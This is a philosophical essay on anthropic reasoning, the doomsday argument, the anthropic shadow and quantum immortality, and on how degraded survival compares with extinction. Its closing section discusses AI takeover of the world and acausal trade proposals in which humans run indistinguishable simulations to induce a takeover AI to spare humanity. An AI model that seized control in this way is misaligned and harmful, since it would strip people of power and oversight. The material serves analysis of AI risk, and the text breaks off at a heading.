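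Bostrom's example of the presumptuous philosopher is the best-known objection to SIA. In it, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two, which they consider equally likely. One theory implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. As the physicists prepare a simple experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, since the second theory is a trillion times more likely to be true. Her reasoning follows from SIA, but it seems absurd to settle a question in physics this way.

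Gerig replies that SSA can lead to equally presumptuous conclusions. In his version, scientists discover that an extinct alien civilisation once ruled the galaxy, but they don't know whether it had a trillion trillion members or a trillion times as many. A philosopher who includes the aliens in her reference class reasons that she would be much less likely to be human if there had been more aliens. She concludes, without looking at the evidence, that the smaller number is about a trillion times more likely.

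Gerig also thinks that the preference for larger populations has a limit. If the pool of possible people is finite, a large enough universe will contain nearly all of them. You would then almost certainly exist, so adding still more people would not make your existence any likelier. He uses this to revive the doomsday argument. He returns to the story of the rooms and supposes that God runs the experiment either once or in a vast number of parallel worlds, and that the Devil either exists in all of them or in none. This gives four theories, each with a prior probability of 1/4:

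- If there is only one world, your existence is a fantastic coincidence, with or without the Devil. Gerig estimates the number of possible people at 2 raised to the power of 10¹⁵, based on the possible connections in a human brain.
- If there are many worlds, you almost certainly exist, with or without the Devil. But a random one of your copies has a 1 in 10 chance of being in room 7 if he exists and a 1 in a million chance if he doesn't.

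The theory with many worlds and a Devil ends up 99.999% probable. Gerig concludes that we should become much more confident that many civilisations exist and that nearly all of them, including ours, die out before producing trillions of people.

Gerig acknowledges that the argument fails if the number of people who exist is always much smaller than the number of possible people. It also depends on a compromise between SSA and SIA. Someone who applied SIA consistently would keep counting extra copies of you even after every possible person exists, because each copy is another place where you could be. With the same number of worlds, as many people are in room 7 with the Devil as without him, so the cancellation returns. Gerig's later paper with Olum and Vilenkin leaves SIA aside, and the three say they disagree about it.

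Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, claims a stronger result that holds under both assumptions. He imagines emptying many urns of different sizes into one large urn and drawing a single ball with the number r. Large urns contribute more balls, but if most urns were very large, only a tiny proportion of the balls would have a number as low as r. Assuming the populations of civilisations follow a Pareto distribution, Simpson finds that the probability of a total population above N is about r/N. There is then a 1 in 2 chance that at least as many people will be born in future as have been born already. If births continue at about 140 million a year, this implies a 13% risk of extinction this century, or about 0.2% a year. The probability of a total population above 2 × 10¹⁵ is about 1 in 20,000.

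Simpson's result holds under SIA because he assumes that the total number of observers does not depend on how large civilisations are, so if civilisations are larger, there must be fewer of them. It seems at least as natural to suppose that astronomy and biology fix the number of civilisations. Larger civilisations would then mean more observers in total, and SIA would cancel the effect as before. So Simpson has not shown that SIA and the doomsday argument are compatible in general.

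SIA can also support a pessimistic conclusion. Katja Grace starts from the idea of a Great Filter, an obstacle that stops nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads across its galaxy. The filter may come before or after civilisations reach our stage. If it comes after, many more observers reach our stage, so SIA favours a filter that still lies ahead of us. But that filter could be something other than extinction. A society that stagnates on its home planet for a million years also fails to spread.

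### Small remnants and vast populations

All the doomsday arguments count observers and ignore how well they live. In the general formula of Gerig and colleagues, our early rank counts against a theory in proportion to the average number of people per civilisation, and nothing else about those people matters. In these arguments, the choice between extinction and degraded survival therefore depends only on how many people would live in the degraded future.

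The plague's survivors are very few. Their 400 million lives over a million years amount to about three years of births at today's rate. Suppose that four futures are equally likely before we consider our rank, that 10¹¹ people have lived so far, and that either all civilisations share the same fate or ours is the only one. SSA then gives these results:

| Future | Total population | Probability before | Probability after |
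|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extinction now | 1.000 × 10¹¹ | 25% | 50.1% |
| The plague's survivors | 1.004 × 10¹¹ | 25% | 49.9% |
| Flourishing across many planets | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 25% | 0.0025% |
| Hellish survival across many planets | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 25% | 0.0025% |

Our rank among observers is about as likely if humanity shrinks to a remnant as if it dies out, so it hardly affects the odds between the two. It also doesn't affect the odds between flourishing and a hellish future of the same size, but it makes both of these large futures much less likely than either small outcome. The doomsday argument can therefore give some comfort to someone who fears that survival could lead to galaxies full of suffering, but it makes galaxies full of happiness less likely to the same degree.

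Degraded survival can also involve a large population, however. If ten billion people per generation stagnated for a million years, about 4 × 10¹⁴ people would live in total. SSA then lowers the odds of this future relative to extinction by a factor of about 4,000. A hellish society of a few thousand people fits our early rank as well as the plague's survivors do. The arguments therefore favour small populations over large ones, whether the people in them live well or badly.

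This matters to anyone who values a future by adding up the welfare in it. If lives are equally good in both futures, the flourishing one in the table contains five million times as much future welfare as the remnant. After the update, it is about 20,000 times less probable than the remnant, so it contributes only about 250 times as much to expected welfare. The additive view gives large futures more importance because of their size, and SSA removes most of that importance by making them improbable.

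Simpson points out that the doomsday argument limits the number of future people, not how long humanity lasts. If people lived almost indefinitely and had very few children, a flourishing society could survive for an enormous time. This is the most hopeful reading of the argument, but it also applies to a stagnant society with few births.

Whether a government should use such reasoning to compare policies A, B and C is a separate question. If the percentages in the three policies are known chances, Thomas (2024) offers a reason not to adjust them. He argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that in normal situations we should match our confidence to the known chances, even if the result will affect how many people ever live. It would be strange if a coin became more likely to land heads because tails would lead to a larger population. This is a strong reason not to update on the population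 that one's own policy would produce. The argument is less helpful if the percentages are guesses about how civilisations in general turn out, because then there are no known chances to match.

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) considers a related argument, which starts from the idea that we are very unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live. The present seems to be a turning point in history, and if humanity has a vast future, whatever happens now will affect all of it. On this argument, we should therefore become more confident that humanity won't outlast the present era. Mogensen thinks the argument avoids the crucial flaw of the original doomsday argument, but he denies that we have to accept its conclusion. The argument gives less support to extinction when the alternative is a small remnant, because our decisions would matter far less if only 400 million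 people came after us. It also counts against a vast hellish future, because our failure to prevent that future would make us extremely important.

### Who counts as an observer like us

SSA requires a reference class, and the results in the table assume that it includes everyone who will ever live. Suppose instead that it includes only people who can think about their own birth rank. If the people in a vast hellish future suffer too much or understand too little to do this, they are not counted. That future then fits our early rank as well as extinction does, and SSA favours it over an equally large flourishing future by about 20,000 to 1. SSA favours the flourishing future instead if its members are so different from us that we exclude them, while the victims of the hellish future are recognisably human and so are counted.

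Knobe and colleagues think the reference class must at least include everyone whose experience is indistinguishable from our own. But if it includes nobody else, all its members believe they have the same rank, and the doomsday argument cannot be made. Any version that reaches a conclusion needs a wider class, and someone has to choose how wide to make it.

Simpson does not regard this as a problem. He was born at a latitude of about 56° north and could count himself as Scottish, British, European or simply human. In each class, the number of people born further south is a reasonable estimate of how many were born further north. Each class gives an estimate of its own total, so the estimates don't conflict. He warns only against choosing a boundary because it lies close to us. For example, relatively few people have been born since nuclear weapons were invented, but it would be a mistake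 to infer that few people remain to be born. If Simpson is right, an estimate for *Homo sapiens* is about the end of *Homo sapiens*, which might come because our descendants have become something else.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) also argue that the choice of reference class makes little difference. They imagine that Alice was born in Wales, has spent her life in a cell and knows nothing about the populations of countries. They consider the probability that someone with all of Alice's characteristics exists and that a random selection from the population picks her. This probability is proportional to the Welsh share of the population. If Alice initially thought every possible split between Wales and the United States equally likely, her probability that Wales is larger rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If the class instead covers the whole of the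 United Kingdom and North America, the formula looks different, but the Welsh share of this larger total is the British share multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain. So Alice learns the same things as before, along with something about how large Britain is.

Brewer and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive results as long as the class is large enough for the question. They present this as an intuitive argument and leave a formal theory for later. They also think reference classes need not involve consciousness, since one could reason the same way about a rock as a sample of rocks. By their standard, a question about vast hellish futures needs a class that includes the people in them, however little they resemble us. That would rule out leaving those people out of the class, which is the choice that made such a future so much more likely than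 flourishing.

If people constantly split, as Everett's theory may imply, nearly everyone lives later than we do, after many more splits. *The Quantum Doomsday Argument* (Wilson 2014) describes the doomsday argument that this creates for believers in the theory, whatever the number of births. The argument fails if the worlds were always separate and merely diverge, as Vinding supposes. Wilson notes that it would be surprising if considerations about evidence settled whether worlds split or diverge, a metaphysical question that the physics apparently leaves open. Someone who believes that people do split could also avoid the problem by counting them by branch weight, since splitting doesn't change the total weight.

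### Survivors and the record of past catastrophes

Our position may also distort the evidence we use to estimate risks. If an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would be here to find evidence of it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that we therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented our existence.

They use a simple model in which a huge eruption occurs in each period with probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, a single period has a 0.5 chance of no eruption, a 0.05 chance of an eruption with survivors and a 0.45 chance of extinction. Among histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption in that period is 0.05/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1/11. Survivors therefore typically find eruptions in one period out of eleven, although the true rate is one in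 two, which is 5.5 times higher. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raise a similar worry about events that would sterilise whole regions of space. In their view, life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not by itself show that such events are rare.

Thomas thinks this is a mistake. He agrees that, for a given P, survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But the fact that they survived for so long is itself strong evidence that P is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel. An example shows how. Suppose humanity has lived through eleven periods with one eruption, Q is 0.1, and the only possibilities for P are 1/2 and 1/11:

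- The probability of surviving eleven periods is about 0.39 if P is 1/11 and 0.0014 if it is 1/2. Survival favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
- Given survival, the probability of exactly one eruption is about 0.39 if P is 1/2 and 0.10 if it is 1/11. This favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1.
- Together they favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Someone who tossed a coin eleven times and got heads once would have exactly the same reason to prefer a 1/11 chance of heads to a 1/2 chance.

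People who believe in the anthropic shadow consider the second piece of evidence but neglect the first. Thomas compares this to interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

Humanity's long existence is evidence that the risk is low, because it would be very unlikely if the risk were high. The idea of the shadow is appealing because this inference resembles a familiar error. If someone fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish, she can't conclude that the pond contains no small ones. But Thomas points out that this assumes the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there are no small fish. Our long existence is related to the risk in a similar way.

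Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars, Jill, whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. She can study the Earth's record and treat its long survival as evidence of low risk without worrying about selection. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts. The only difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason to treat that as evidence about volcanoes.

Thomas applies the same criticism to an estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long would be about a million times less likely if the annual risk were 7 × 10⁻⁵ than if it were 10⁻⁸. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that this evidence might be worthless if a species needs that long to produce people who can study their own history. Thomas replies that we learned how long our species has survived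 from fossils and other evidence, and that this survival counts as evidence in the usual way even though we could not have found a much shorter history.

His argument relies on the principle that confidence should match known chances, which some philosophers reject because it can conflict with how they prefer to treat people who do not know who they are. But one can find the Jack and Jill example persuasive without accepting SIA, and it now seems to be up to defenders of the shadow to explain what Jack knows that Jill doesn't. The argument concerns what we can infer about risk from past survival, not whether one should expect to be alive after the next catastrophe.

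The model treats Q as known, but in practice it is at least as uncertain as the rate of eruptions. Q determines how often a catastrophe leads to survival, perhaps in a degraded state, rather than extinction. By the same reasoning, if people have lived through several enormous eruptions, their survival is ordinary evidence that such eruptions usually leave survivors. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) mentions a speculative hypothesis that the eruption of Toba in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago, reduced humanity to about a thousand people. If this is true, a population a tenth of the size of the plague's remnant now has billions of descendants. One uncertain case is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that a small group of survivors would stay degraded for a million years.

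## Quantum immortality and the expectation of bad survival

Some believers in Everett's theory think a person should expect to survive every future danger, because she can only ever find herself in a branch where she is alive. Philosophers call this idea quantum immortality. It comes from a thought experiment, and leading Everettians reject it as a guide to action. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* names Carroll, Wallace and the philosopher David Papineau among them. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) says the idea may well be true, but he calls it one of the strongest arguments against suicide and urges any reader considering suicide to seek professional help.

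If the idea were right, nobody would ever expect extinction. What people should expect instead might be survival in a very poor state.

### Survival without health or company

In Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a closed box dies if a radioactive atom decays within an hour, which has a probability of 50%. On Everett's theory, the cat dies in branches with half the total weight and lives in the others. David Lewis asked what the cat should expect to experience. According to the University of Manchester's summary of his answer, there is no experience of being dead, so the cat should disregard the branches where it dies and divide its expectations among the rest. It should therefore be confident that it will live.

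Lewis saw that this reasoning, if it works, also applies to illness, accidents and old age. Each leaves some branches, with a tiny total weight, in which the person survives, usually only barely. *Many worlds* (2011) quotes his conclusion that we should mainly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". He took this as a reason to hope that Everett's theory is false, but not as evidence that it is.

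*Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) lists loneliness among the things Lewis feared, along with illness and mental infirmity. Suppose you and a friend each survive a danger in 1% of branches by weight, independently. Your friend is then alive in only 1%, by weight, of the branches in which you survive. After a few such dangers, almost all the branches in which you survive contain nobody you know.

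Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, named this prospect "eternal quantum torment" and argued that we shouldn't expect it. In Turchin's account, the argument is that what matters is being conscious, not just being alive. In the branches where someone is still conscious after a car accident, the car is more likely to have missed her than to have left her barely alive. Severe brain damage also reduces the capacity to suffer, and people who emerge from a coma often remember very little. Turchin replies that cancer, paralysis and depression can cause long suffering without clouding consciousness.

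The prospect may be less bad over longer periods, because survivors become more likely to have been cured than to have stayed close to death. Suppose a dying patient has a 1% chance each year of lasting another year in the same condition, and a one in a million chance of a complete cure that would keep her well for a decade. Surviving ten years without the cure has a weight of 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, while the cure has a weight of 10⁻⁶. Among the branches in which she is alive after ten years, the cured ones outweigh the others by a hundred trillion to one. Turchin likewise thinks that nobody would stay close to death for thousands of years, because even very strange rescues would become more likely than repeated narrow escapes.

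But this helps only if the bad condition is precarious, and a poor society can be quite stable. If the plague's ten thousand survivors had a one in a million chance of dying out each year, their population would still exist after a million years in branches with about 37% of the weight. So the argument should reassure the patient, but it does little for someone who fears that humanity will stagnate.

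*Quantum Suicide?*, the University of Illinois' answer to a worried reader, points out that nothing in quantum mechanics favours misery over any other state. This is true across all branches. Lewis's fear arises because he counts only the branches where the person survives, and people who survive a nearly fatal event are often left in poor condition.

### What to expect and what to care about

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* calls the two sides immortalists and mortalists. It counts Max Tegmark as an immortalist because of a 1998 paper of his. Tegmark has since concluded that people should expect to survive only with the ordinary probability. He also stresses that most deaths are gradual, so consciousness can fade in every branch.

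Papineau gives the most direct reply to the immortalists in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*. He was answering the philosopher Peter J. Lewis, who had argued that Everett's theory would make it rational to join the cat. Papineau thinks the answer depends on which of two principles a person adopts. The first is to consider only how things turn out for her living successors. The second is to consider every outcome in proportion to its weight, whether or not she has a successor there to experience it. If she follows the second, a 50% risk of death is just as bad as it would be in a single world.

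Papineau finds no good reason to prefer the first principle. He rejects the argument that only experiences have value, so that a branch where a person is dead counts for nothing. A person can reasonably want their garden to flourish after their death, even if nobody ever sees it. And if a future containing that person's experiences is good, a future without them is worse. The argument would also imply that death doesn't matter in a single world, which hardly anyone believes.

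He calls the jump from 50% to 100% "premature renormalization". A survivor can be certain afterwards that he has survived, but that doesn't make survival certain beforehand. Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, discusses Lewis's version and defends the Everettian account of probability. Carroll adds that if a person loses a dollar in one branch and wins a million in another, the loser is no better off, because the two are different people after the split. Likewise, the survivors in some branches don't help those who die in others.

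The immortalists would be right on one version of the theory. Some physicists and philosophers have suggested that branches exist only where a mind picks them out. On that view, a future without minds is not a branch, so extinction could never occur in one. Papineau remarks that, on such a theory, there would be no danger in acts that will probably destroy all sentient life. However, most Everettians explain branches by decoherence, which does not depend on minds.

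*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that mortalists and immortalists are answering different questions. The ordinary weights tell us what will happen, but when a person asks which future she should expect to find herself in, only the branches that contain her are relevant. The paper compares her to someone wondering what sort of home she could give a child, who can ignore where she would live if she stayed childless.

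Wallace concedes that he has no conclusive argument against the immortalists. His formal proof covers how an agent should weigh outcomes once she has decided which ones count, so it cannot settle a dispute about which ones count. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, mortalists who want to call their opponents irrational must either add a principle about which preferences are rational or hold that two people were there all along, one of them already destined to die. Either assumption would be awkward for Everettians who pride themselves on assuming very little.

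The paper is probably right that nobody can prove the immortalist irrational, but its own comparison with having a child shows how little this establishes. A woman may know what home she could give a child, but she can't decide whether to have one by considering only the futures in which the child exists. Similarly, knowing what survivors would experience doesn't tell anyone how much it matters whether there are survivors. The paper also limits its defence to value that comes from a person's own experience, and so leaves out nearly everything a government should consider.

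### From persons to civilisations

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* contains a story in which humanity has run on a new kind of fusion reactor for twenty years when physicists discover that the reactors should be triggering vacuum decay. This is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything without warning. The physicists calculate that everyone should expect to be dead within five minutes. After much debate, they conclude that Everett's theory is true and that the reactors have been destroying humanity in nearly all branches from the start. But switching them off immediately would cause famine and war. People get used to the danger and come to see those who still want a shutdown as fanatics, and the reactors keep running.

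The choice in the story is between degraded survival and extinction in nearly all branches. Suppose the reactors destroy half the remaining branch weight every five minutes, so that 1/4,096 of the original weight is left after an hour. If flourishing is worth 100 and degraded survival 5, keeping the reactors on for that hour and then finding a painless way to stop them is worth at most 100/4,096, or about 0.02, while switching them off now is worth 5. An immortalist who looks only at survivors compares 100 with 5 and leaves the reactors on.

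The paper suggests that immortalism would win because people could live with it, and it treats this as evidence of what they really value. It acknowledges that most of the people who started as mortalists are dead and have no preferences. This seems a decisive weakness, since a poll of only the survivors will make a deadly policy look popular.

Turchin distinguishes several ways a person's guaranteed survival might be connected to humanity's. If a disaster on a submarine would kill everyone aboard together, the whole crew survives in any branch where one sailor does. In a pandemic, however, one person can survive while everyone else dies. Turchin also considers branches where civilisation survives every danger and settles space, and he assumes that these would outnumber the branches with a lone survivor.

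Whether they do depends on whose survival one takes for granted. Suppose a plague fails to spread in 1% of the weight, and in the other 99% it leaves ten thousand survivors out of ten billion people. Humanity survives in every branch, so taking its survival for granted still leaves 99% of the weight degraded. But a particular person survives in one in a million of the degraded branches. The branches where she is alive consist of the 1% of the weight where the plague never spread and about 0.0001% where it did. If she takes her own survival for granted, she should be 99.99% confident that civilisation will be intact. So someone who accepts quantum immortality for herself can't simply apply the same expectations to humanity.

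Miller and Turchin ask what believers in quantum immortality should think about the cause of humanity's survival. The thought experiment, by James Miller, concerns someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He gives a 10% chance that he is wrong about the danger, and treats this as a fixed fact that is the same in every branch. If he is right, humanity survives only through quantum luck, in 1/128 of the weight. The expected surviving weight is

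0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1/128 ≈ 0.107.

About 93% of it comes from the possibility that AI is safe. But there will be some survivors whether or not AI is safe. If he reasons that he is certain to be one of them either way, he learns nothing about AI from surviving, and the chance that it is safe stays at 10%.

Miller and Turchin present this as a paradox, because someone sure of his survival could apparently use the first answer to learn about AI before anything has happened. But a government has no new evidence, so its estimate of the danger today should remain at the original 90%. The 93% figure is what survivors should believe once the danger has passed, if they count themselves by weight.

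Miller and Turchin also discuss a "future anthropic shadow", the idea that people should already be seeing events that will help them survive later. One suggested example is a growing risk of war over Taiwan, which might slow AI development by cutting the supply of chips. They admit they have not shown how this could work, and it is hard to see how it could. Branches heading for catastrophe still contain people today, so there is no reason to expect to be in a branch that avoids it. Even if the idea did work, it would not guarantee a good future because, as they note, it does not rule out worlds with suffering on an astronomical scale.

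### Leaving out the empty branches

Suppose a catastrophe leaves humanity flourishing in 1% of the weight, surviving in a degraded state in 9%, and extinct in 90%. Someone who considers only branches with survivors divides the first two figures by 10%:

| Outcome | Share of all the weight | Share of the weight with survivors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flourishing | 1% | 10% |
| Degraded survival | 9% | 90% |
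| Extinction | 90% | – |

Degraded survival now looks like the main problem, although extinction has ten times its weight. Nothing in any branch has changed.

Now compare this catastrophe with two others. In the second, a rescue turns every extinct branch into a degraded one. In the third, the degraded branches die out as well. With flourishing worth 100 and degraded survival 5, the results are:

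| Catastrophe | Flourishing | Degraded | Extinct | Weighted sum | Average over branches with survivors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 1% | 9% | 90% | 1.45 | 14.5 |
| With the rescue | 1% | 99% | 0% | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| Degraded branches also lost | 1% | 0% | 99% | 1 | 100 |

The average over survivors ranks the three in the opposite order to the weighted sum. It makes the rescue look harmful, because the people saved are worse off than those who would have flourished anyway, and it gives a perfect score to the catastrophe with the most extinction. The average view had a similar problem when it pooled everyone across branches, but here the mistake arises even for someone who thinks each branch's value is the sum of the lives in it.

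Leaving out the empty branches is sometimes sensible. Suppose a government is stocking a store of seeds and tools for use after the catastrophe. Nobody will open it in the extinct branches, so the designers should plan for what survivors will need. Degraded survival makes up 90% of the weight with survivors, so they should choose tools that people can repair without factories. But the government must also decide how much to spend on the store, and that decision should take into account that survivors will exist to use it in only 10% of the total weight.

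Leaving out the empty branches is also harmless when every option has the same surviving weight, because dividing all the totals by the same 10% cannot change their order. But an impartial judge who leaves them out goes wrong when the options differ in surviving weight, as they do when extinction is at stake.

If the 9% is hellish and worth −50, the weighted sum is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, and the average over survivors is −35. Both are negative, so by either measure this catastrophe is worse than extinction in every branch, though the average makes the difference look ten times as large. Someone who fears hellish survival therefore doesn't need to ignore the extinct branches, because the weighted sum already counts the suffering in full.

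### Ending bad branches

The third catastrophe in the table suggests a disturbing argument. If humanity ended itself in every branch where things went badly, everyone who still existed would be living in a good one. Turchin describes a proposal of this kind by Paul Almond, in which a whole civilisation accepts extinction in every branch where it doesn't get the result it wants. Turchin rejects the proposal because he thinks such a civilisation might survive only in bizarre circumstances, for instance inside a simulation run by a hostile power.

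A more basic problem is that ending a branch never adds weight to the others. If the degraded branches, which have 9% of the weight, die out, the flourishing ones still have 1%, and the people in them are no more numerous and no happier. Only their share of the surviving weight rises, from 10% to 100%. A policy adopted before the branches split can move weight from bad outcomes to good ones, as a better vaccine would, but destroying a bad branch after the split only leaves that branch empty.

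On the additive view, ending the degraded branches therefore helps only if their whole future has negative value. Ending them loses 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 if that future has a value of 5, and gains 0.09 × 50 = 4.5 if its value is −50. The gain does not depend on quantum immortality, and it would be the same if humanity flourished in no branch at all.

The value of a branch's future depends on everything the branch might later become. Suppose life in a degraded society is somewhat bad, so that its future is worth −2 if nothing changes and 100 if it recovers and flourishes. With a 5% chance of recovery, its future is worth 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 100 = 3.1, and ending it would be a loss. The break-even chance is about 2%. For a hellish society worth −50, it is one in three. These sums leave out what people suffer before the recovery and assume that they flourish as soon as it begins. Still, unlike an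 extinct society, one that looks hopeless after a generation has a very long time in which to improve.

Anyone who decided that a branch should end would also have to trust their judgement about lives that may differ greatly from their own. Suppose they think the branch's future has a 60% chance of being worth −5 and a 40% chance of being worth +5. The expected gain from ending it is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. But they can't correct a mistake afterwards, and they may learn more if they wait. The people who live there are likely to know things about their lives that nobody else does.

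The attempt could also fail. If it ended 99% of the degraded weight and left the remaining 1% in a hellish state, the weighted sum would fall from 1.45 to 0.955. An immortalist has even more reason to worry about this, since he expects to be wherever there are survivors, including the branches where the attempt went wrong.

The victims have the strongest objection. Ending an inhabited branch kills everyone in it and benefits no one elsewhere. They could fairly say that they never agreed to die to make the average look better. Carroll's point about the lost dollar applies to them too, because happy people in other branches can't compensate them for their lives. And a government with the power to end a society usually has some power to relieve its suffering. On the additive view, raising a hellish future from −50 to 0 does as much good as ending it, and it leaves people alive to benefit if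 things improve.

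## Could surviving branches pay for survival in lost ones?

Branches that have already separated cannot send each other help, but according to one proposal, people in some branches could still make survival more likely in others. Suppose an AI takes over the world in some branches, while humanity keeps control of its AI in the rest. People in these winning branches could devote some of their resources to whatever the AIs in the lost branches want, on condition that those AIs let humans live. An AI that expected this might leave humans a small reserve, such as the Earth, and take everything else.

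The people in the reserve would be permanently powerless, so this would be degraded survival even if they lived comfortably. The proposal also works only against a danger that can respond to an offer, so it would not help against a plague.

### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who can neither communicate nor affect each other, so each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. One party could be an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, the usual example of an aim that has nothing to do with people. In a winning branch, people work out whether such an AI would spare humans after a takeover, and make paperclips if it would. In a lost branch, the AI predicts this and spares the humans, because that policy leads to more paperclips across all the branches.

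The AI's restraint does not cause anyone to make paperclips. The trade therefore appeals mainly to agents who would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and an AI that considers only what it causes would refuse. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, describes a version that might persuade this AI too:

1. In a winning branch, humanity settles a large part of the universe with the help of AI that shares its aims.
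2. It runs many simulations of societies that are about to build a powerful AI. They are realistic enough that an AI just capable of taking over the world cannot tell that it is in one.
3. When an AI takes over a simulated world, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to prevent other dangerous AIs but otherwise leave people alone, and to alter its own code so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years.
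4. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is a simulation.
5. If it complies, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If not, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

An AI in a real lost branch cannot rule out that it is in one of these simulations. If it assigns probability q to being in one, then by complying it gains 10q planets on average and gives up 1 − q, so it should comply if q is above 1/11. It may later become confident that its world is real, but by then it can no longer harm the humans.

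Matolcsi says that, despite his title, there is no trick, because people in luckier worlds are paying for the survival of people in unluckier ones. He would pay an AI less if fewer people survived or if they survived in a worse form. An AI that killed many people while taking over would lose part of its ten-planet payment, and one that killed everyone but ran their minds on computers would get only two planets.

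### The price

Let p be the total weight of the winning branches, and suppose a reserve costs an AI a fraction c of its branch's resources. The lost branches have a weight of 1 − p, so the weighted cost to their AIs is c(1 − p). If the winners offer a fraction x of their own resources, the weighted payment is px. Assuming that all branches have equal resources and that the AIs value resources in proportion to their amount, the winners must offer at least

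x = c(1 − p)/p.

One planet is a minute part of the reachable universe, but sparing it may also cost the AI time. The fastest way to build spacecraft might make the Earth uninhabitable, and distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach as space expands. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses one five-billionth of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards us, he puts the loss at no more than one hundred-millionth. These figures give the following minimum offers:

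| Weight of winning branches | c = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | c = 10⁻⁹ | c = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20% | almost everything | unaffordable |

Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to raise 10⁻⁷ of the winning branches' resources. If a reserve takes 10⁻⁸ of a branch's resources, this is enough only when the winning branches have at least 1/11 (about 9%) of the total weight. If it takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, they need only about 0.2%.

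The number of simulations does not appear in the formula. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a persistent critic of the proposal, argues that an AI concerned with the outside world has no reason to care how many simulations are run. To such an AI, a reward of ten planets for each of a million simulations is worth the same as ten million planets for one. Matolcsi accepts this for ideal reasoners, but he would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over may not reason ideally.

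### How much weight the winners have

Soares's main objection is that there may be almost no winning branches. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of keeping control of AI need not think that it does so in 20% of future branches. If success depends mostly on fixed facts about how hard AI is to control, nearly all branches may fail together. Soares imagines that success would require 75 fair quantum coin tosses to come out right. The winning branches would then have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³, and would have to trade all their resources for a single star in each lost branch. He guesses that people in a doomed branch have surviving counterparts in an even smaller share of branches.

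Matolcsi and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt think chance matters far more than that. If one researcher's life's work reduces the risk by one in ten billion, the tiny accidents that determined whether she was born can change the outcome in far more than 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight. Soares agrees that chance could make a large difference over fifty years, because different people would be born. But people in branches that separated that long ago share less of our history, and they have many more lost civilisations to rescue.

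If surviving branches can trade for survival in lost ones, there is a new reason to make branches differ. *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?*, a 2025 post that links to the proposal, raises this possibility. Like the two vaccines considered earlier, two strategies for controlling AI might each have an independent 50% chance of working, with each strategy working either in every branch or in none. Choosing between them with a quantum coin raises the chance that some branches win from 50% to 75%. If only half the weight wins, it can trade for reserves in the other half. The chance that people in a given branch survive in some form therefore rises to 75%, though their chance of flourishing is still 50%. Without trade, the coin would help only those who care how outcomes are spread across branches.

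Greenblatt proposes a kind of insurance to widen the pool of contributors. Suppose three inhabited planets each face an independent 50% risk of losing control of their AI. If they agree that any planet that keeps control will help save people on the others, people on a given planet die only if all three lose control, which has a probability of 1/8. As a cautious estimate, he also suggests that evolved species might control 1% of all resources and give a millionth of their share to saving others. That would be just enough for reserves that need 10⁻⁸ of all resources.

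Soares replies that competent civilisations can find out that they are competent before they join, and that nobody wants to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a visible tumour. Greenblatt thinks competent civilisations should honour the agreement they would have made before they knew. He compares this to a bet on an unknown digit of π, in which a reliable predictor gives you $10,000 if the digit is odd, but only if you would have handed over $100 had it been even. Before anyone checks the digit, being someone who would pay is worth $4,950 on average, but once you know the digit is even, paying just loses you $100.

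If paying is rational even then, a civilisation could base its trade on its initial chance of success instead of the weight of its winning branches. But decision theorists have not agreed that it is rational, and the winners might not think so either.

### Other buyers

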